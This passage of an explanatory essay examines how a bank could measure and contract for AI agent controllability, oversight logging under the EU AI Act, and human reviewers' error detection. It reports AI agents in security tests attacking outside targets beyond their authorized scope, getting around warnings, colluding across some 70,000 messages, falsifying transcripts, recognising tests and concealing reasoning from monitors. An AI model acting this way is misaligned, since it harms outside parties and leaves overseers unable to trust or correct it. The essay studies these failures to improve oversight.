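It is unclear how many of AISI's 19 actions went against the agents' instructions. AISI says it had not specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or not to manipulate people. Out-Law, a legal news service, quotes AISI's technical report as saying that nobody had "explicitly told" the agents what was prohibited online. But OpenAI says both actions by its model used the internet in ways the prompt had forbidden, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested*. The accounts may be compatible, for instance if the prompt named the systems the agent could work on but included little about the rest of the internet.

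A contract must state whether an action is out of scope when the operator has neither permitted nor prohibited it. If everything the operator has not permitted is out of scope, all 19 actions count. If only explicitly prohibited actions are out of scope, somebody has to check each action against its prompt, and an operator can improve the score by writing shorter prompts. However, under the stricter first rule, an agent also breaks the contract when it downloads a harmless tool without permission. The bank could list the systems and types of action that it permits, and require the agent to ask a clerk about anything else.

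AISI later measured how much the wording of the instructions matters by giving GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, difficult security exercises in a simulation. The simulation had no real network access, but the internet appeared to be open by accident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly.

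A supplier could therefore pass a test that uses a careful tester's instructions but fail with a hurried clerk's, so the bank should test with instructions its clerks have written. The two remaining cases are arguably worse than the 60, because their instructions left much less room for misunderstanding. Counting how often the agent asks for permission is also not enough, because Astra often asked (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies (27%).

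### One model, many rates

OpenAI ran its own tests of whether Astra stays within its authorized scope. In one, it replayed 54,218 past tasks from Codex, its coding agent, inside the company. It kept the earlier conversation fixed, had each model produce the next turn with simulated tools, and used a monitoring program to flag misbehavior. A severe flag marks an action that a reasonable user would probably not have expected and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

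The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports an external comparison from AISI's simulation, which measured how often each model completed an attack on an outside target with OpenAI's cyber filters off.

| What the test counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on an off-limits decoy during very hard security tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
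| Attempts to get around a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Unintended outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with a written policy on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Severe flags in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Completed attacks in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI concludes that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its scope, and all of its tests in the table support this. AISI's simulation ranks the two models in the opposite order. One possible reason is that the simulation counts an attack only if the model completes it, which takes skill as well as willingness, so a weaker model's failed attempts don't count against it. The resulting figure doesn't measure obedience, but the bank may still want one that combines skill and willingness, because it cares about damage.

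Astra's 29.2% is also more than twice the 12.0% in the system card, although both come from AISI simulations of the same type of attack. Companies also keep changing their test conditions. OpenAI published the system card on September 3 and by September 22 had updated some of the alignment tests and added new results. A contract that requires "below 5% on the scope test" therefore has to specify the version of the test.

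Severe flags are so rare that even the huge replay leaves the size of the reduction quite uncertain. Astra got 34 severe flags and Sol got 73, a reduction of 53%, with a 95% interval of about 30% to 69% if the flags are independent. Despite the lower total, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, or worse if it concludes that nothing in the test is real. Anthropic's three incidents involved three models. According to Help Net Security, they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real, which a count of incidents does not show. The oldest recognized that the systems were real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 correctly concluded that it was on the live internet, then decided that it was in a simulation and continued. The newest, a research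 prototype, concluded that its target was real and stopped, although Anthropic says that even this model went too far.

Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, examined Astra's chain of thought, the text that a model generates while working on a problem. Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Given these results and its short testing time, Apollo believes that the low rates of misbehavior it saw are not substantial evidence in either direction.

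A little algebra shows how much recognition can distort a result. Let a be the share of runs in which the model recognizes the test, and let r₁ and r₂ be its rates of out-of-scope actions with and without recognition. The tester observes

r = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests (r), recognizes half of them as tests, and always behaves well when it does. Then its rate of misbehavior in the tests it doesn't recognize (r₂) is only 2%. If it recognizes 99% of the tests, the same r implies an r₂ of 100%.

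The correction only works if the tester knows a, and recognition may not show in the chain of thought. OpenAI reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than Sol can and includes less incriminating information in it, so estimating a from the chain of thought seems to be getting less reliable.

Visible awareness of being tested can't explain Astra's improvement in the replayed tasks. Astra showed such awareness in 9.6% of them and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed it, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags. The replays also seem fairly realistic. A model asked to pick the real record out of a pair chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

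The bank could avoid part of the problem by counting out-of-scope actions in daily operation, where the agent has no test to recognize. Failures there would have real consequences, so the bank should start with an agent that can read applications but can't pay out money.

### The shelved release

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that in late September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Measurements of controllability can evidently stop a product's release, but neither "reliably" nor "controllable" is testable until someone defines it numerically.

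It isn't clear whether OpenAI has published a pass mark for GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra mentions a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that a model must pass before internal use, but doesn't give the pass mark. In its account of the preparations for Astra, OpenAI says it strengthened its alignment thresholds after one of the July incidents. The alignment chapter of the system card reports many rates but doesn't specify which of them would have blocked the release.

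OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although the model tried to get around a warning in 19% of runs in one test, and then held back GPT-6.1. Without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 was worse or the limit had become stricter. There are decent reasons not to publish one. A pass mark means little if the tests change within three weeks, and a company may prefer to weigh how serious the failures are.

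The bank could require its own agent to complete 500 runs on its clerks' instructions without an out-of-scope action, which would support a rate below 0.6% at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate as low as Astra's 0.063% for severe flags would require about 4,800 such runs. Limiting what the agent can reach takes less work. AISI draws a similar lesson from its incident, that good containment shouldn't depend on the model complying with its boundaries.

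### Eighty-four days

Dates are often more informative than counts for assessing accountability. On June 18, 2026, an AI agent accessed an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This came to light in August, and the Australian government learned of it on September 10, 84 days after the access.

The 84 days combine the time to discovery, which depends on monitoring, with the time from discovery to notice, which depends on whether the people who know are willing and obliged to tell. The discovery happened in August, which limits how long each delay could have been. In AISI's case, the out-of-scope actions began on July 25, the security team noticed them on July 28, and AISI published its report on August 4, after notifying the software platform involved.

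| | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice | Event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 44 to 74 days | 10 to 40 days | 84 days |
| AISI's test | Up to 3 days | Up to 7 days | Up to 10 days |

A contract that only says "the supplier shall inform the bank within three days of discovering an incident" sets no limit on the time before discovery, which was the longer of the two Medicare delays. It also gives the supplier a reason not to look for incidents. The AISI case shows that controllability also depends on how quickly an incident is discovered. AISI contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovery, but the activity had gone on for up to three days, so a faster stop could have saved at most that hour.

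Average time to discovery has the same flaw as average response time to complaints, because incidents that nobody discovers don't enter the average. The average can also get worse because an organization looks for old incidents. AISI is now auditing its past tests, and if it finds an incident from a year ago, its average will get worse. The bank could instead stage 20 harmless out-of-scope actions without telling the monitoring staff, and count how many they find within 30 days. If they find 14 within three days and never find the other six, the median time to discovery will look excellent, so the bank should also report that they missed 30%.

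### Tracing 70,000 messages

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A contractor and two people from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

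METR also ran what amounts to an attribution test. It drew 100 messages at random and searched about 1,300 transcripts, the records of what individual agents had done, for the action that produced each message. It found the agent and the action for 93 messages, a likely agent for six more, and no agent for one. METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts account for well over 95% of the activity. One miss in 100 supports a share of at least 95.3% at 95% confidence, so "well over" is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports.

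In an earlier attempt, using a first set of about 285 transcripts, METR identified who wrote only three of 15 messages about the attack. A larger set of transcripts from OpenAI later raised the score. An attribution score therefore depends on how much of the record the auditor can see, and a contract that sets a threshold for it should also grant access to the full record.

The records had other defects that a completeness score would miss:

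- The agents had chosen their own names. Two agents with the same task both called themselves "PHASEONE" plus a suffix, and METR at first took the word for a stage of a project.
- The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them. In about 139,000 checks the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours, which would be useless for a loan approved at 14:05.
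- Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. METR found only small, obvious tests, but it can't rule out that it missed subtler ones.

METR also had to leave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in their analysis but isn't confident it would have noticed them. People would have been more reliable, but they couldn't have read so much in the time available.

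### From an agent to a person

Even if METR had traced all 100 messages, it would have had only a list of agents, and an agent can't owe anyone an explanation. Following the orders back doesn't help either. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received assignments that traced back to one coordinating agent, which is also software.

On June 26, agents gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system. An outage on July 4 led to an investigation, and OpenAI paused some tests. It approved a restart on July 7, and by the next day agents were exchanging unauthorized messages again. METR attributes the approval to OpenAI without identifying who gave it. METR had no mandate to investigate further because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards, the company's own investigation and the planned remedies.

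Naming one person as responsible might be unfair if several people each made a defensible decision. Under Bovens's definition, a company can be the actor that has to answer, and nobody needed to trace a message to know that the company was OpenAI. Tracing messages is much more useful for finding out what to repair.

METR only partly met Bovens's definition of a forum. It questioned nine researchers, eventually received the data it asked for, and published its findings, but it couldn't impose consequences. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgment calls, but it stands by its conclusions.

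If the bank replaces its loan system with an agent, it can make clear in advance who is accountable for the agent's actions. Before each run, the bank should log who approved the run, what the agent may do and when the permission ends. A tester could then pick 50 of the agent's actions and count how often an outsider can identify the approver within a day. The tester should also ask the approvers whether they knew they would be accountable for the agent.

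## European law on logging and human oversight

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs and allow human oversight. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so these requirements will apply to the bank's loan system from December 2027. The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses the system. Here the supplier is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

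In 2026 the EU postponed these duties. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

### Which duties come with a number

Article 12 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it. This requirement covers the model's actions, which the ISO/IEC measure of user activities leaves out. But Article 12 doesn't list the events a loan system must record, and the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A tester therefore can't calculate what share of the required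 events the log contains.

Remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd by camera, is the exception. Its logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. A tester can count how many records are complete.

Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months is short for a loan, because a customer may stop paying in the second year, when the record of who approved the loan could be gone. The Act requires financial institutions to keep the logs with the other documentation they keep under financial services law. This rule doesn't cover suppliers that aren't financial institutions, so their contracts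 with these institutions should set one period for both sides.

Article 14, on human oversight, is harder to test. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, use it as their main example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address. These are the duties in all four articles, sorted by what a tester could count:

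| Duty | Article | What the law fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the logs | 19, 26 | At least six months |
| Have people verify a biometric match before anyone acts on it | 14 | At least two people |
| Log each use of remote biometric identification | 12 | Four items |
| Provide a stop button or a similar procedure | 14 | It must exist and lead to a safe state, but there is no time limit |
| Log relevant events in other high-risk systems | 12 | No list and no threshold |
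| Enable overseers to understand the system, interpret its output and override it | 14 | No measure |
| Enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias | 14 | No measure |
| Make the system such that people can oversee it "effectively" | 14 | No measure |

The Act requires two people to verify a biometric match separately, but a tester can count reviewers much more easily than she can check their independence. Suppose each reviewer recognizes 60% of false matches. If they judge independently, both miss 16% of false matches (0.4 × 0.4), compared with 40% for one reviewer. If the second reviewer simply agrees with the first, the figure stays at 40%. The two-person rule has an exception for police, border and asylum authorities where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

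*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 obliges the provider to deliver a system that enables overseers to remain aware of this tendency, but they can be aware of it without resisting it. Warnings may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that they make people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias. But the provider controls only the warning, while a deployer such as a bank decides how many applications a clerk must process in an hour. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe the division of responsibility for addressing this bias between providers and deployers as asymmetric.

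### The standards that should fill in the detail

The Act leaves technical detail to *harmonized standards*, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the request of the European Commission. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, these standards turn legal requirements into technical specifications and help providers demonstrate compliance.

The original plan was for a single draft standard, prEN 18229-1, to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), still cited it under a title covering all three in December 2025. The plan now has three parts. Part 1 covers only logging, Part 2 covers transparency (StandICT.eu, *AI trustworthiness framework*), and Part 3 covers human oversight.

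CEN and CENELEC sent Part 1 to their members for comment in May 2026. Part 3 followed in the summer, and Germany's standards institute, DIN, set October 7, 2026 as the deadline for German comments (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Neither part is a European standard yet.

Some of Part 1 is freely available. According to its introduction, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) links its general requirements to "levels of traceability" and sets rules for how a provider determines exactly which events to log. The table of contents includes continual reassessment of the events chosen. Providers would apparently still draw up their own lists, but by a prescribed procedure, which is better than letting the parties shorten the list as they like. The free pages contain no threshold for completeness and no definition of the levels. A supplier has to buy the draft to learn whether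 it contains either, and DIN charges at least €105.20 for Part 3.

The headings DIN publishes for Part 3 include "Reaction timeframe", "Overload and conflict" and "Testing for automation bias", and there are separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. The reaction timeframe comes directly after the identification of risk scenarios, which suggests that each provider will derive a time limit from its own risks instead of following one set by the standard. The bank would then have a documented limit to test against, but it couldn't easily compare two suppliers.

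The headings also distinguish retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. The distinction matters for the loan system because nobody looks at a small loan before the money goes out. The bank could have a clerk review a sample of yesterday's approvals, have the system alert the supervisor when approvals come too quickly, or have the supervisor watch the screen all day. A measure of oversight has to fit the arrangement, so time to react is important for an alert but nearly irrelevant for a next-day review.

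Defects in the drafts may remain in the first editions of the standards. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their AI standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If members approve a draft at the comment stage, there is no formal vote and the comments go into the next edition. The first edition may therefore still lack a threshold even if a member objected to its absence. Part 1 also builds on the ISO/IEC draft on AI system logging, and iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 14, 2027 as that draft's publication date. That would leave providers less than six months before the duties apply.

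### Checklists or experiments

According to Langer and colleagues, auditors have two basic options until the standards are available. They can use a checklist, with items such as "There is a stop button" or a confirmation that the overseer has received adequate training. Or they can watch overseers at work for a set time and record whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and correct the decisions that need correcting.

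A checklist costs little, but an auditor can use it to confirm compliance without finding out whether the oversight works. Experiments can test this, though they require people who know how to run them, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. It is also unclear how often an auditor should repeat them, and whether a software update or a change of staff calls for a new one. Langer and colleagues suggest that an auditor start with the checklist and run an experiment if the result is unclear. But a bank with a certificate for every clerk would clearly pass the checklist, so the auditor would not run an experiment even if the clerks' oversight was ineffective.

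Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if an organization justifies it after the fact. A bank can avoid this by writing down the test and the pass mark before it knows the result.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

The experiment can use *signal detection theory*, a method from psychology that describes how people tell a signal from noise when the evidence is imperfect, as when a doctor looks for a tumor on an X-ray. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying it to overseers, with the system's errors as the signal. An overseer's *sensitivity* is how well she can distinguish errors from correct outputs, and her *response bias* is how readily she reports an error when something looks suspicious.

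Suppose the bank has the loan system propose a decision on every application that now goes to a clerk. The clerk either accepts the proposal or flags it as wrong. Of 1,000 proposals, 50 are wrong, and she flags 30 of these along with 95 correct ones. The names for the four outcomes are standard, and Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, define them in the same way:

| | Clerk flags it | Clerk accepts it | Total |
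|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal is wrong | 30 hits | 20 misses | 50 |
| Proposal is correct | 95 false alarms | 855 correct rejections | 950 |

The hit rate is H = 30/50 = 0.60, and the false-alarm rate is F = 95/950 = 0.10. To get from these to sensitivity, the theory assumes that every proposal leaves the clerk with an impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong proposals look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and in the simplest version both follow a normal curve of the same width. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

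d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0. A d′ of 0 means that the clerk flags wrong proposals no more often than correct ones. Response bias has a formula as well:

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)) = 0.51

A c of 0 is neutral, and a positive value means the clerk hesitates to flag. If the bank tells her to be less hesitant and c falls to 0, she will catch about 39 of the 50 errors but also flag about 210 correct proposals. Her d′ is still 1.53, because she is no better at telling errors from correct proposals. To raise d′, the bank has to change what she can see or how well she can use it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats monitoring as signal detection, lists poor interfaces, too little time and a lack of attention, motivation or training as obstacles.

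Only 30 of the clerk's 125 flags (24%) are right, mostly because errors are rare. If the supplier improved the model so that only 5 of 1,000 proposals were wrong, the same clerk with the same H and F would catch 3 errors and raise about 100 false alarms, so only 3% of her flags would be right. A contract that required half of all flags to be right would penalize clerks for working with a better model.

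The effect of the clerk's review depends on what happens after she flags a decision. If her flag reverses the decision, 20 errors remain and she creates 95 new ones, so 115 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong, compared with 50 without her. With a hit rate of 0.60, reversing the decisions she flags reduces errors only if her false-alarm rate is below about 3%. If a second person instead reviews each flagged application for 15 minutes and gets every case right, the bank spends about an hour of work for each error found, which seems manageable.

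With only 50 errors in the test, the 95% interval for d′ runs from about 1.2 to 1.9, so the bank can't tell a clerk who scores 1.5 from one who scores 1.7. The bank also has to know which 50 proposals are wrong, but when it refuses a loan, it doesn't find out whether the customer would have repaid it. The tester can plant errors, such as an income with a missing digit, but then d′ applies only to errors of that kind.

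Unfairness is even harder to assess. Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that an auditor who wants to measure how well people detect it must first choose a standard of fairness. A single refusal may also look reasonable even if the system refuses women more often than men with the same finances. A clerk who sees one application at a time might have a d′ near 0 for detecting this disparity, however careful she is.

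### Why an override rate says little by itself

An *override rate* is the share of a system's decisions that people reverse. It's a tempting measure of oversight because the bank can read it from the log, without knowing which decisions were wrong. If p is the share of wrong proposals and clerks reverse everything they flag, then

override rate = p × H + (1 − p) × F.

This is one equation with three unknowns, so very different clerks can produce the same rate:

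| | Wrong proposals in 1,000 | Errors caught | Correct proposals reversed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk above | 50 | 30 | 95 | 12.5% |
| A clerk who flags at random | 50 | 6 | 119 | 12.5% |
| A perfect clerk with a worse model | 125 | 125 | 0 | 12.5% |

A rate of zero is just as ambiguous, since the clerk may not be checking the decisions or the model may have made no mistakes. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. If the rate doubles in March, the model may have become worse, or the clerks may have become more suspicious after a newspaper article. If a regulator demanded a minimum rate, clerks could meet it by reversing a few decisions at random each day. The rate becomes useful once the bank knows from planted errors or a second review how many reversals were justified and how many errors got through.

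### Whether overseers catch errors

Recent experiments mostly give discouraging results. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, each with a recommendation from an AI system. They told the participants that the system was 96% accurate, but it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, then in 60%, 50% and finally none.

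The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so the physicians correctly rejected the AI's advice 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 did.

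Half the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the recommendation, which should keep people from simply following the machine. But in the last block this group scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Their answers before seeing the advice had not become less accurate over the four blocks, so some of them evidently heard the sound correctly and then changed their answer because of the recommendation.

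Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight succeeds if the person and the system together do better than the system alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In the first block, the physicians fell short of the system's 90%. In the other three, they did worse with the system than without it. The setting was artificial, since the system failed within 40 cases and the physicians had no patient to examine. In the last block, the sound also didn't match the picture on the screen, which may explain part of the drop. But a slower decline in a busy clinic would probably be harder to notice.

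Teachers did better in a simpler task. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with each answer already marked right or wrong, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The correct grade was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. Half of the teachers were told that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest that an algorithm had. When the correct grade was 8, teachers who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off. On average, teachers were 1.39 points off if they were told the 5 came from a colleague and 1.59 if they were told it came from an algorithm.

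Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label increased the remaining error by 22%, based on a regression estimate of 0.30 points. The plain averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. For grades that were too generous, the label made no statistically significant difference. If bank clerks behave similarly, the errors they leave in place will more often be unjustified refusals, which only the customer notices.

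In a study for the European Commission that was closer to the loan system, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some used a system designed to be fair and others used a discriminatory one. Participants followed both equally often, according to the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), so their sensitivity to discrimination, in signal detection terms, was about zero. Choosing the fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions, which human oversight did not do.

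ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a better result from a field experiment in lending, where "structured disagreement" between people and an algorithm reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals. The improvement came from corrections in disputed cases, while the overall standard for approval stayed the same. This pattern fits higher sensitivity, because a bank that only became more lenient would also have approved more bad loans. It suggests that people help most when a procedure directs their attention to the right cases.

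### Green's objection and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make matters worse by lending legitimacy to flawed algorithms. Agencies and vendors can point to the human in the process, who takes the blame if something goes wrong.

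The clerk who missed 20 of 50 errors is in that position, because with a d′ of 1.53 she was bound to miss some, much as a driver with two seconds' warning is bound to crash now and then. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), partly agrees, writing that adding a human doesn't by itself ensure better outcomes and shouldn't serve to deflect accountability. EDPS also lists as flawed the assumption that a system will hand over control when a case is unusual. If a forged payslip led to a high estimate for a small loan application, the loan system wouldn't hand it over, so no clerk would see it.

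The text of the AI Act partly answers Green's objection. Article 14 treats oversight as a safeguard for risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and risk management. Its duties fall on companies, not on the clerk. But a bank can still blame her internally, and the text doesn't help if regulators accept her presence as proof that the remaining risk is under control.

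A more substantial reply is that oversight can work under the right conditions. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, concede that training and confidence scores have had inconsistent effects. They also note the irony of asking people to supervise a system whose purpose is to outperform them. Still, they point to cases in which human operators did find a system's errors, and they name four conditions for effective oversight. A bank could attach a measure to each:

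| Condition | For a clerk at the bank | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the decision before it takes effect | Share of her corrections that take effect in time |
| Epistemic access | She can find out what she needs to know about the case, the system and the risks | d′ for planted errors |
| Self-control | She isn't exhausted or under pressure to agree | Change in d′ between the first and last hour of a shift |
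| Fitting intentions | She wants to find errors | Whether her bonus depends on speed |

The last measure is the weakest, because a clerk can want to find errors despite a bad bonus scheme. The third shows why a hit rate isn't enough. If the hit rate falls during a shift, the clerk may be seeing less, which a break might help, or she may have become more reluctant to flag errors, perhaps because a manager complained about false alarms.

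An organization can wrongly claim to meet all four conditions, so they don't refute Green. He doesn't call for abandoning oversight, but wants agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit it to public review, before they adopt an algorithm. He and his critics could therefore accept the same test and disagree mainly about how often organizations will pass it.

To test the loan system, the bank could have its clerks decide 1,000 applications with known answers, once with the system's proposals and once without, using different applications of similar difficulty. It would allow the arrangement only if the clerks and the system together made fewer errors than either alone. The clerk in the example would fail if her flags reversed decisions, because 115 errors are more than 50. The bank would then have to send her flags to a second reviewer or improve the model. If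 it kept the arrangement anyway, the test record would show that the bank, not the clerk, had accepted the errors.
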